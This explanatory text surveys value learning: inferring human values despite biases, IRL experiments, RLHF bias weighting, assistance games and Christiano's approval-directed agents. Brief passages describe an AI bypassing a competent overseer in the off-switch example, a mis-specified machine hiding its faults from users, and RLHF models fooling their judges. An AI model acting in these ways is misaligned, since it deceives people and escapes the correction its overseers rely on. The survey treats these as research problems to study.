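However, the policy might already contain this detail, because it includes what each person would pay in every circumstance. The conjecture requires the sensible pair to contain information that the policy lacks. As evidence that it does, Armstrong and Mindermann point to disagreement about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People differ over the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order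 of the questions affects how people assess their own values. Anyone picking out one sensible pair would therefore have to specify whose judgment it follows, and on what occasion.

That shows that there are many sensible pairs, but not that all of them are long, since one might have a short description. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which they call indicative but not a proof. That failure is weak evidence about description length, because a short program can be very hard to find.

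The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the degenerate pairs and its own opposite, so simplicity still couldn't distinguish it from them. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favors the wrong answers.

### Attempts to rescue simplicity

One critic thought the argument proved too much, since it would also apply to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and they too could choose a degenerate division, with everything in the laws and nothing in the starting conditions. Yet simplicity has served physics well. The parallel is fair, but the choice of division has fewer practical consequences in physics. An engineer will build the same bridge with either of two theories that agree about every event. A machine that serves lunch can choose different meals depending on which account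 of a customer it uses, even when the accounts agree about everything the customer does. Physical laws may also be real in a way that the reward function is not. Another participant in the debate would have been astonished if people actually had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximize.

A measure of simplicity that counts running time would not clearly exclude the degenerate pairs. The planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two are slower. The greedy planner, for example, has to run the person's whole policy once for every available action to find the one that scores 1. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed both up by letting the planner read the reward function's code and find the policy inside it.

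Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. A mixture of them might still pass, such as one that treats the person as acting out of habit in half of all situations and as wanting whatever they do in the other half. The requirement also doesn't exclude the opposite pair, because reversing the signs leaves the planner and the reward function about as complex as before.

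A more promising suggestion is to assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. One proposal scores each planner by the average reward it would earn across many possible reward functions, and treats high-scoring planners as more likely because evolution would have favored them. This counts against the planner that ignores rewards and the anti-rational planner, which implies that people want the opposite of what they choose. But a perfectly rational planner gets the highest score, and it is compatible with any behavior if the reward function is $R_\pi$, so the proposal favors the conclusion that people never make mistakes.

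Armstrong and Mindermann also considered looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

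If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she wants to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Reading her code this way works only if the parts labeled "cards" and "chance of winning" represent what their names suggest, and a brain has no such labels.

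### The assumptions people share

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, and that it cannot get these assumptions from observation. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

Value learning methods already contain such assumptions, though they can be easy to miss. In the Boltzmann formula, choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, and reversing both signs leaves that product unchanged:

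$$(-\beta)(-r) = \beta r.$$

A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. Researchers reasonably require $\beta$ to be positive, but they could not have inferred that requirement from any record of choices.

People seem to distinguish one another's values from their biases without difficulty, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human brains as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These shared assumptions are useful to a machine that has to operate among people, but agreement doesn't make them correct. Where cultures judge the same behavior differently, a designer has to choose which culture's assumptions to use.

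*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples of such assumptions. One is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. This is so obvious that a programmer might never think to state it, and might build it in unknowingly while correcting "obvious" errors in the data. Other assumptions are more contestable, such as that moral values matter more than tastes, or that an idealized version of a person would be free of unconscious prejudice. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand. They expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the AI does and revise them, so the AI will be working with the wrong values until they finish.

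A simple simulation illustrates why it matters what a machine learns first. A recommendation system picks one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Users are more likely to finish videos that match their preferences or exploit their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. A system that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with an average score of −2.4 on a scale where 0 means doing something else. When a system chose the video each user would like best, users finished only 46% of the videos but scored about 3.

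The scores depend on how heavily the simulation penalizes a poorly matched video, but the simulation illustrates that an AI can predict well and still serve users very poorly. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly rather than learn biases first and deduce values from them.

Armstrong and Mindermann still hoped that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards would let a learner infer the rest from data. Assuming that human errors are random noise is too strong, and assuming only simplicity is too weak, but many assumptions lie between the two. Some researchers have since built such assumptions into their methods. Choosing an overseer for an AI to follow is another way to make one.

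### Later results on recovering rewards

Researchers have continued to prove theorems about when behavior reveals a reward function. These theorems concern an ambiguity that exists even when the person is rational, or irrational only in a known way, so they do not contradict the impossibility result, though some seem to.

Economists have studied this ambiguity since the 1990s. Rawat and Rust explain that the basic difficulty is having more unknowns than observations. With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function has 30 values, but choice probabilities give only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add to 1. Setting each reward equal to the logarithm of the action's probability always fits the choices perfectly, but this is a noisy version of rewarding people for whatever they do.

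A common solution is to assume a reward for one action in each state, which provides the missing 10 values. For example, a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction set the reward for quitting at zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behavior perfectly.

Another solution is to observe the same person in a second, sufficiently different environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method that lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes the expert. The method learned an equally transferable reward function from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

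Their guarantees assume that the expert behaves optimally apart from a known amount of noise. Villin and colleagues show that otherwise the error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short. The guarantee is therefore reassuring for an expert who makes small mistakes, but it would help little with an anti-rational salad-lover. New environments don't help with such a person either, because the two minus signs cancel in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann had already noted that observing a rational agent in enough environments resolves the older ambiguity, but not necessarily the one between values and biases.

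The same limit applies when people compare outputs, as in RLHF. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of human preference identifiable if infinitely many comparisons generated by it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behavior. The definition assumes that the comparisons come from that model. If a judge always preferred the worse of two answers, the comparisons would be as consistent as a good judge's, and the reward model would learn to score the worse answers higher.

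## Researchers who kept inferring values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner cannot infer people's values without assumptions about their values and mistakes, and that it cannot learn those assumptions from behavior. Researchers who kept inferring values therefore had to choose the assumptions themselves. Useful assumptions have to be true of real people and strong enough to rule out absurd explanations of their behavior, such as that a person hates everything they choose.

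### Writing particular biases into the model

The most direct approach is to describe a few biases by hand and estimate their strength from data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which leads people to plan an early night and then stay up late. They had in mind cases like someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit.

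The people in their examples walk through a small grid of streets to get lunch at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two donut stores. Suppose someone values the cafe more overall but finds donuts tempting at close range. If they are naive about their own discounting, they take the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut store, and end up eating there instead. If they are sophisticated, they foresee the temptation and take a longer route that avoids the store.

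The algorithm computes how likely each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and degrees of self-knowledge is to produce the observed walk, and raises or lowers each combination's probability accordingly. From the naive walk, it infers that the person either chooses very noisily or is naive. If they are naive, they must value the cafe more than donuts, because they set out toward it, but not by enough to resist the store.

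The route a person takes can reveal more about their preferences than a count of their meals. In one test, a person ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, taking the long way round. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise. The algorithm of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe.

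They then asked 50 people the same question, and 27 of them (54%) chose the cafe, which could easily happen by chance if people were evenly divided. A larger experiment with 120 participants gives better support. These participants had already seen the person favor the cafe on earlier days, and they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the new walks.

The normative assumption here is that people really want undiscounted value and that discounting is a bias. This builds in the conclusion that the person choosing between a late video and sleep really wants sleep. The algorithm doesn't allow for the possibility that the earlier plan was the mistake. Evans and colleagues also judged success by human intuition, and listed finding an alternative standard as a priority for later work.

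Researchers can model only the biases they have thought of, but that list has grown. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models limited attention. The drivers in its model plan with a simplified picture of the road, which tends to include an object only if noticing it improves the plan enough to be worth the effort. Habit also affects what drivers notice, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice.

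They tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could explain such a driver as someone who likes ice. In a simple driving game, the car slips sideways on ice 40% of the time and may hit a parked car. They gave the IRL method the true rewards and 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. The method could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discount rate.

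Even the best fit was poor. The imagined ice-lover drove more erratically than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also favored one of two ice patches that the real driver had crossed about equally often. Overlooking ice therefore produced different behavior from liking it, at least when the liking took a simple form. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which allows reward functions and planners of any form.

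The method recovered the attentional biases of simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, in scenes taken from real traffic. But Banerjee and colleagues supplied the reward function and inferred only the biases, whereas value learning has to infer the reward function. They also have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

### Learning how a person plans

Researchers can do harm by writing the wrong human bias into a learner. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner whose only modeled bias is hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

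Rohin Shah and three colleagues used this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, and tried to avoid the problem by learning a person's whole planner from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, because a person who consistently worked against their own wants would also satisfy it. So in one version they also told the learner what the person wanted in some of the tasks, and in another they also assumed that the person was close to optimal.

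They represented the planner as a neural network. For the version that assumes near-optimal planning, they trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent. Then they adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behavior. Starting from good planning keeps the search away from solutions in which the person wants the opposite of what they pursue.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on twelve simulated demonstrators moving around grids with rewards on some squares. Some discounted future rewards hyperbolically, some could see only nearby rewards, and others were too confident or too cautious about where their moves would take them. Half of the demonstrators also chose their moves with Boltzmann noise. To score each learner, the researchers planned optimally for the reward it had inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned. They also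 moved the walls and tested how well the learner predicted the demonstrator's actions. The table shows averages over the twelve demonstrators.

| What the learner assumed | True reward earned, as a share of the maximum | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 59% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59% |
| One planner for all tasks, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 60% |
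| One planner for all tasks, close to optimal | 86.4% | 61% |
| One planner for all tasks, and nothing more | 2.6% | 69% |

The learner in the last row did not assume that the demonstrators were any good at getting what they wanted. It was the best at predicting their actions and by far the worst at inferring their goals. Anyone who chose among these learners by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that earned almost nothing, a result that Christiano's argument gives reason to fear.

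The other learned planners did better than either standard assumption, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with exact planning raised the score from about 87% to 98%. Exact planning also scored at least 96% with four of the five demonstrators who were biased but not noisy, even though it assumed they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, whatever detours they took. But exact planning scored only about 9% with some of the noisy demonstrators. The researchers concluded that for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between assuming known biases and learning everything from data.

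For tasks with "known" rewards, someone would have to say what the real people doing them wanted. The assumption that people are close to optimal is believable when they are walking to lunch, but less so for the decisions they most need help with.

### How much a wrong model distorts the result

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters whether a small flaw in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that either can happen.

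Their pessimistic theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observations, they construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They do this by changing the person's behavior at exactly the actions the learner observed. Real people's biases are unlikely to coincide so precisely with the actions in a dataset.

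Their optimistic theorem rules out such people with a smoothness condition. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never turns them toward vanilla. The expected error in the inferred reward then obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big).$$

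Here $\theta^*$ contains the numbers that define the true reward, and $\tilde\theta$ contains the learner's estimates. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the person's real behavior $\pi^*$ differs from what the model $\tilde\pi$ predicts for someone with that true reward, and it is zero when the two agree. The constant $c$ is larger when behavior responds more sharply to reward. Because the left side is a squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the typical error that the bound allows.

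Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and then with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the position of the pad from their flights. It started with a model of nearly optimal players, and its estimates improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' real habits into that model.

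This bound is encouraging for anyone improving models of human error, but it depends on how the person would act given their true reward, which a learner can't measure without knowing that reward. Suppose the person from the first section, who picks A over B 75% of the time, has a true reward gap of 1.10, with $\beta = 1$. A learner that assumes $\beta = 0.9$ will infer a slightly larger gap of 1.22, while one that assumes $\beta = -1$, meaning that people tend to pick what they like less, will infer a gap of −1.10.

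Once fitted, both learners predict the observed 75% exactly, so we need the true gap to see which has the better model. Given a gap of 1.10, the model with $\beta = 0.9$ predicts that the person picks A 73% of the time, a divergence of about 0.001. The model with $\beta = -1$ predicts 25%, a divergence of about 0.55. Hong and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they knew where the landing pad was. They also assumed that the data would single out one reward function if the learner had the right model, and warned that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could produce catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

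### When mistakes are informative

Human mistakes can even help a learner that understands them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes an agent that can pursue either of two rewards at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behavior does not reveal which one it prefers. An optimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the risk. A learner that knows about the optimism can learn more from this agent than from the rational one. But a learner that assumes the optimist is rational may conclude that falling into the hole isn't so bad.

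Uncertainty helps in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who choose between two options without knowing all the facts. Suppose a doctor prescribes a treatment whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the doctor is indifferent between a 20% risk of missing an illness and an 80% risk of treating a healthy patient, so the doctor must consider missing an illness four times as bad. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously healthy, almost any doctor would make the same decisions, and an observer could not learn how this one weighs the two errors. The paper also gives conditions under which an observer can recover the exact tradeoff from someone whose decisions are not optimal.

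People also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. An observer sees what the person watches but not how much they enjoy it.

Suppose first that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks toward zero. The observer can then simply guess that the person's most recent choice is the best option. If each choice is worth between 0 and 1 and the person loses at most $f(T)$ in total over $T$ choices, the observer's guesses lose at most $1 + f(T)$. With $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the observer loses at most 101 over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice.

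However, the observer may learn only the person's favorite. Someone who only watches thrillers might dislike everything else or might be just as happy with a comedy, and the difference matters once a machine has no thrillers left to offer. The observer learns more if the person's estimates of their own tastes converge on the truth but they keep choosing with Boltzmann noise. Suppose they settle into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%. With $\beta = 1$, thrillers are worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, more than comedies and $\ln 6$, or about 1.79, more than horror films.

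Both guarantees assume that people eventually learn what is good for them and act on it. That is plausible for films, where feedback is quick. But someone who has watched videos late at night for twenty years has also settled into a pattern, and under this assumption the habit would count as a preference.

### Letting a language model look for bias

In RLHF, biased comparisons produce a biased reward function. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May 2026 by Horter, Markham and colleagues, uses the Linda problem as an example. People read that Linda is outspoken and was concerned about discrimination as a student. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

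With a single fixed $\beta$, the reward model learns to give the popular answer a higher score. Horter and colleagues instead set $\beta$ separately for each comparison. A language model acts as an evaluator and estimates the probability $D_f$ that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The weight of the comparison is then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-k(\tau - D_f)\big)},$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, $k$ was 30 and $\tau$ was 0.40. A choice with a 30% estimated chance of bias gets

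$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3}} \approx 0.95,$$

and a choice with a 50% chance gets $1/(1+e^{3}) \approx 0.05$.

Suppose that in four comparisons of the same two answers, people choose the biased answer three times and the sound one once. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the best fit scores the biased answer higher by $\ln 3$, about 1.10. Now suppose the evaluator estimates a 50% chance of bias in each of the three choices of the biased answer and a 30% chance in the choice of the sound one. The best fit then scores the sound answer higher by about 2.6, because the one trusted comparison outweighs the other three.

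Horter and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of questions covering 29 kinds of cognitive bias. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the sound one, and used these choices to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the trained model gave the sound answer only 1.8% of the time. With the adjusted weights it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better than 1. Even when the annotators made five biased choices for every sound one, the model trained with adjusted weights gave the sound answer 53.5% of the time. Accuracy on an unrelated test of truthfulness barely changed.

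The evaluator has to judge the choice itself, not only whether the question is tempting. In a smaller experiment on 205 questions, weights based on the chosen answer gave 54.6% sound answers, while weights based only on the question gave 9.4%, about the same as a fixed $\beta$. A tempting question that someone answers well is especially useful evidence, and a method that gives little weight to every tempting question discards it.

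In this approach, the evaluator's judgment supplies the error model, so the results depend on whether the evaluator can recognize a bias. The share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias on which the evaluator was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for four kinds on which it was close to guessing.

For some kinds of bias, the evaluator consistently rated the sound answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this by checking its scores against 20 labeled examples of each kind and reversing them where necessary. This is a practical case of the missing minus sign in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The unlabeled comparisons could not have shown whether the scores needed reversing, so someone had to say which answers were biased.

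Probability theory settles that question for the Linda problem. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's stated preferences, but defend their method by saying they apply it only to errors that psychologists have documented for decades. That defense holds for errors in probability, but it would not cover a model that marked someone's religious or political judgments as biased. Because the annotators were simulated, it is also unclear how the method would perform with real people, whose biases may be less consistent and harder to spot.

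### Machines that know they are unsure

The methods so far infer a reward function from data that people have already produced. In an assistance game, the machine learns the person's goal while the two of them work together. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters $\theta$ that define it. They try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

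where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the machine, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The machine gains by finding out what $\theta$ is, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept corrections.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The 2016 paper showed that the person can play optimally by considering only the present situation and the goal, not past events. This makes the game easier to analyze, though real people get tired, change tactics and remember what the machine did last time.

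In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued for building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and treat human behavior as the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty matters because a machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist correction, since it can't achieve that objective if it is switched off.

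He and his colleagues used a simple model, the off-switch game, to show why uncertainty helps. Suppose a machine could book a trip for someone. It estimates an 80% chance that the trip is worth 5 to them and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. Booking it without asking has an expected value of $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine proposes the trip and lets the person stop it, and the person stops only bad trips, the expected value is $0.8 \times 5 = 4$. The machine does best by leaving the person in control, because a decision to stop it would be evidence that the trip was bad.

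This reasoning relies on the machine's beliefs about human error. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting for them is worth

$$0.8 \times 5\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 10\,e = 4 - 6e.$$

Waiting is better than booking without asking only if $e$ is less than one third. If the machine's estimate of the person's error rate is 40%, the expected value is 1.6 for waiting and 2 for going ahead, so the machine will go ahead. If the true rate is only 10%, waiting would have been worth 3.4, and the machine has bypassed a competent person because its model of their mistakes was wrong.

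A defender of assistance games can reply that a machine should sometimes overrule people who are usually wrong, as a parent overrules a toddler near a road. That is reasonable if the machine correctly judges who is usually wrong. But an off switch is most valuable when the machine is mistaken, and its mistake might be about how often people are wrong.

As Taylor and colleagues warned, such caution fades as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the trip is a good one, it will wait only for a person it believes errs less than about 2% of the time. That confidence may come from a faulty model of human error, as in the example of the thousand evenings. Assistance games therefore give a machine a good reason to accept correction early on, but they don't remove the need for an accurate account of human mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate human model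 is essential.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on very small problems, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tried them in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, although real houses have regularities, such as walls and roofs, that an assistant can learn. Each correctly placed or removed block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

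A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. The assistant had to learn to guess the plan and act on its guesses at the same time, and its score also depended on what its partner did. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves with the help of a neural network. In AssistanceZero, the network also predicts the person's next action and the reward an action will bring, but it leaves the choice of action to the search, which uses these predictions to find helpful actions under uncertainty.

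Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero with a simulated builder on houses that were not used in training. Alone, the builder used about 200 building actions and completed 70.8% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the builder used 158 actions, 21% fewer, and the pair completed 79.8% of the house, with the assistant contributing 27%. With the standard method in its basic form, the builder used about 203 actions and the assistant contributed nothing.

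The assistant also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions with it than without it. They rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections too. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this kind of training could replace RLHF for language models. In RLHF, a model can earn a high score by fooling the people who judge it, and it has little reason to ask what they meant. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's real goal, so fooling them gains nothing. This holds in Minecraft because the training program has the plan of the house and can count the correct blocks. Outside such a simulation, an assistant has to estimate the person's goal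 from their words and actions. If its model of the person doesn't account for how people can be fooled, it may mistake a misled user for a satisfied one.

The normative assumptions in this experiment are easy to accept. The builder knows exactly what they want, their goal does not change, and any block that differs from the plan is a mistake. These assumptions would be doubtful for someone designing their own home, who might see a wall go up in the wrong place and decide they like it there.

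### Who knew the right answer

For narrow value learning, these results are a substantial answer to the critics. They show that inferred values can still be useful when the error model is flawed. They also support Armstrong and Mindermann's hope that modest assumptions could be enough, since assuming that people are fairly good at a task excluded the inverted solutions that Shah and colleagues' learner otherwise found.

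It is a weaker answer to Christiano's doubts about the ambitious project. In most of these experiments, someone knew the right answer without having to infer it from behavior. Programmers wrote the simulated walkers' rewards, a game designer placed the landing pad, and the Minecraft players had a plan to follow. Researchers used this knowledge to check their results and often to build the method. The simulated builder in Minecraft, for example, imitates how people act when working toward a given goal, so making it required knowing the goal. Nobody has that knowledge about a person's life as a whole or about what a city should become.

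The most promising way to infer values may be to learn how people err on questions whose right answers are available, then correct for the same errors on questions whose answers are not. People who underestimate how long it takes to write a paper probably also underestimate how long it takes to build a railway, and a machine could correct for both. None of these experiments tested whether corrections carry over between such different tasks. Shah and colleagues thought people plan the same way across variations of one task but probably have different biases in different kinds of task, because they rely on rules of thumb specific to each.

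The approach would also work better for some mistakes than for others. The writer and the railway planner will both agree they were wrong once the deadline has passed. But measuring someone's errors in other tasks would not settle the conflict between watching a late video and sleeping.

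## Approval-directed agents

A machine can act on a person's judgment without first working out what the person values. Christiano proposed a way to do this in *Approval directed agents*, an essay he posted on 1 December 2014. It describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an approval-directed agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

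### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Most thinking about AI safety at the time concerned goal-directed agents, which predict where each action will lead and choose the one with the best outcome. If $U$ scores outcomes and $V(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give action $a$, the two kinds of agent maximize different things:

$$\text{goal-directed: } \mathbb{E}[U(\text{outcome of } a)], \qquad \text{approval-directed: } \mathbb{E}[V(a)].$$

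Hugh cares about outcomes too, and will usually rate an action highly because he expects it to turn out well. Arthur and a goal-directed agent act differently when the goal can be reached in a way Hugh would not have chosen. An agent whose goal is an empty inbox might delete all of Hugh's mail. Arthur would predict a very low rating for that and sort the mail instead. But the rule can also make Arthur perform worse. A goal-directed chess program will give up its queen if that wins the game thirty moves later, while Arthur will do so only if it expects Hugh to understand why.

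In the basic version, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each action, without Hugh actually rating anything. If Arthur could answer questions in plain English, it could estimate what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give each action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

Christiano also considered a harder case, in which Arthur can learn only from examples. Hugh occasionally enters a rating, and Arthur learns to predict what he would enter. Christiano expected that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings, because it would only choose the action it predicted Hugh would rate highest. Christiano still would not have used this version when the stakes were high. For instance, someone other than Hugh might enter ratings, and these could influence Arthur as soon as it expected them.

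A crude approval-directed agent needed no new technology. Christiano had recently written a program that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for each step of a calculation. He could instead have labeled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his labels. The program could then have used either method or asked him for more examples.

### Why Christiano proposed it

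The proposal predates the 2015 essay arguing that goal inference needs a model of human mistakes, although it looks like an answer to that argument. The undated index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* fits this order, listing the approval essay second and the goal inference essay twenty-first.

Another reason the 2014 essay gives for approval-directed agents is that their mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh felt apathetic and judged every proposal superficially, Arthur would do lackluster work and Hugh would soon notice. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the fault, because its users would correct it if they found out.

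Christiano also wanted to avoid locking in early decisions. A machine given the wrong goal, a bad theory of decision-making or bad starting assumptions about the world might never correct them. Arthur's designers commit to very little in advance. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does whatever Hugh would approve of then, and it can repair its own design or even change its overseer if Hugh would approve.

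Finally, the overseer's job is easier under this proposal because they only have to judge the agent's next action. Someone who sets a goal for a very powerful machine may have to judge the entire future, which Christiano thought only an extremely intelligent overseer could do. He hoped to start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together.

*Recent AI safety work*, a short announcement of his early essays, lists approval-direction among "ideas for building useful agents without goals" and does not mention goal inference.

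The argument about human mistakes does support the proposal, however. Christiano could not see how to extract values from the imaginary table of everything a person would do, but Arthur, the agent, doesn't need to extract them. It can look up how Hugh, its overseer, would rate an action after hours of thought, and act on that rating. This requires good predictions of Hugh but no model of his mistakes. But Arthur will repeat any mistake Hugh would still make after that much thought.

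Christiano drew a similar connection in *Abstract approval-direction*, about a year after the original proposal. He wrote that extracting values from behavior would require a better understanding of human limitations and seemed to him much less promising than defining a process of reflection. He thought that if researchers did infer preferences from behavior, they might do better to infer what people want an AI system to do than which future they want, because a rougher correction for human error might be enough. The irrationality argument was therefore added support for an idea he had already proposed on other grounds. He may have had it in mind earlier, but he did not give it as a reason.

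### The diamond in one of two boxes

*Abstract approval-direction* shows how little an overseer needs to know with the example of a machine choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which one with enough investigation, but for the machine to choose well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given what the machine knows and how long it has to think.

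Suppose the machine's evidence makes A 70% likely, and Hugh rates each box by his own probability that it contains the diamond. Hugh has the same evidence and one further clue that the machine can't see. The machine expects a 60% chance that the clue has raised Hugh's probability for A to 90%, and a 40% chance that it has lowered it to 40%. The expected rating for A is then

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.70,$$

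which is the machine's own estimate. Hugh's extra knowledge makes no difference to the choice, so an overseer with only the machine's evidence would do just as well. An overseer who knows less is a problem. If Hugh had none of the evidence, he would rate both boxes 0.5, and the machine would have no reason to pick A even though A is the better bet.

Christiano concluded that the overseer must know "everything that AI system knows — and nothing more." This is a modest demand compared with judging a future that may span billions of years. It also means that people can actually carry out the reflection and use the resulting ratings to train a machine, which he considered a large practical advantage. But the overseer must know more as the system learns more. If a system has read every paper in chemistry, its overseer has to understand whatever it learned from them that matters to the decision.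 Christiano called it an open question whether AI assistants could help people do this.

### The bridge that might collapse

An overseer who knows more than the machine can even make its decisions worse, depending on how they rate. *Approval directed agents* imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of a collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the other. The expected ratings are

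$$\text{cross: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99, \qquad \text{detour: } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01.$$

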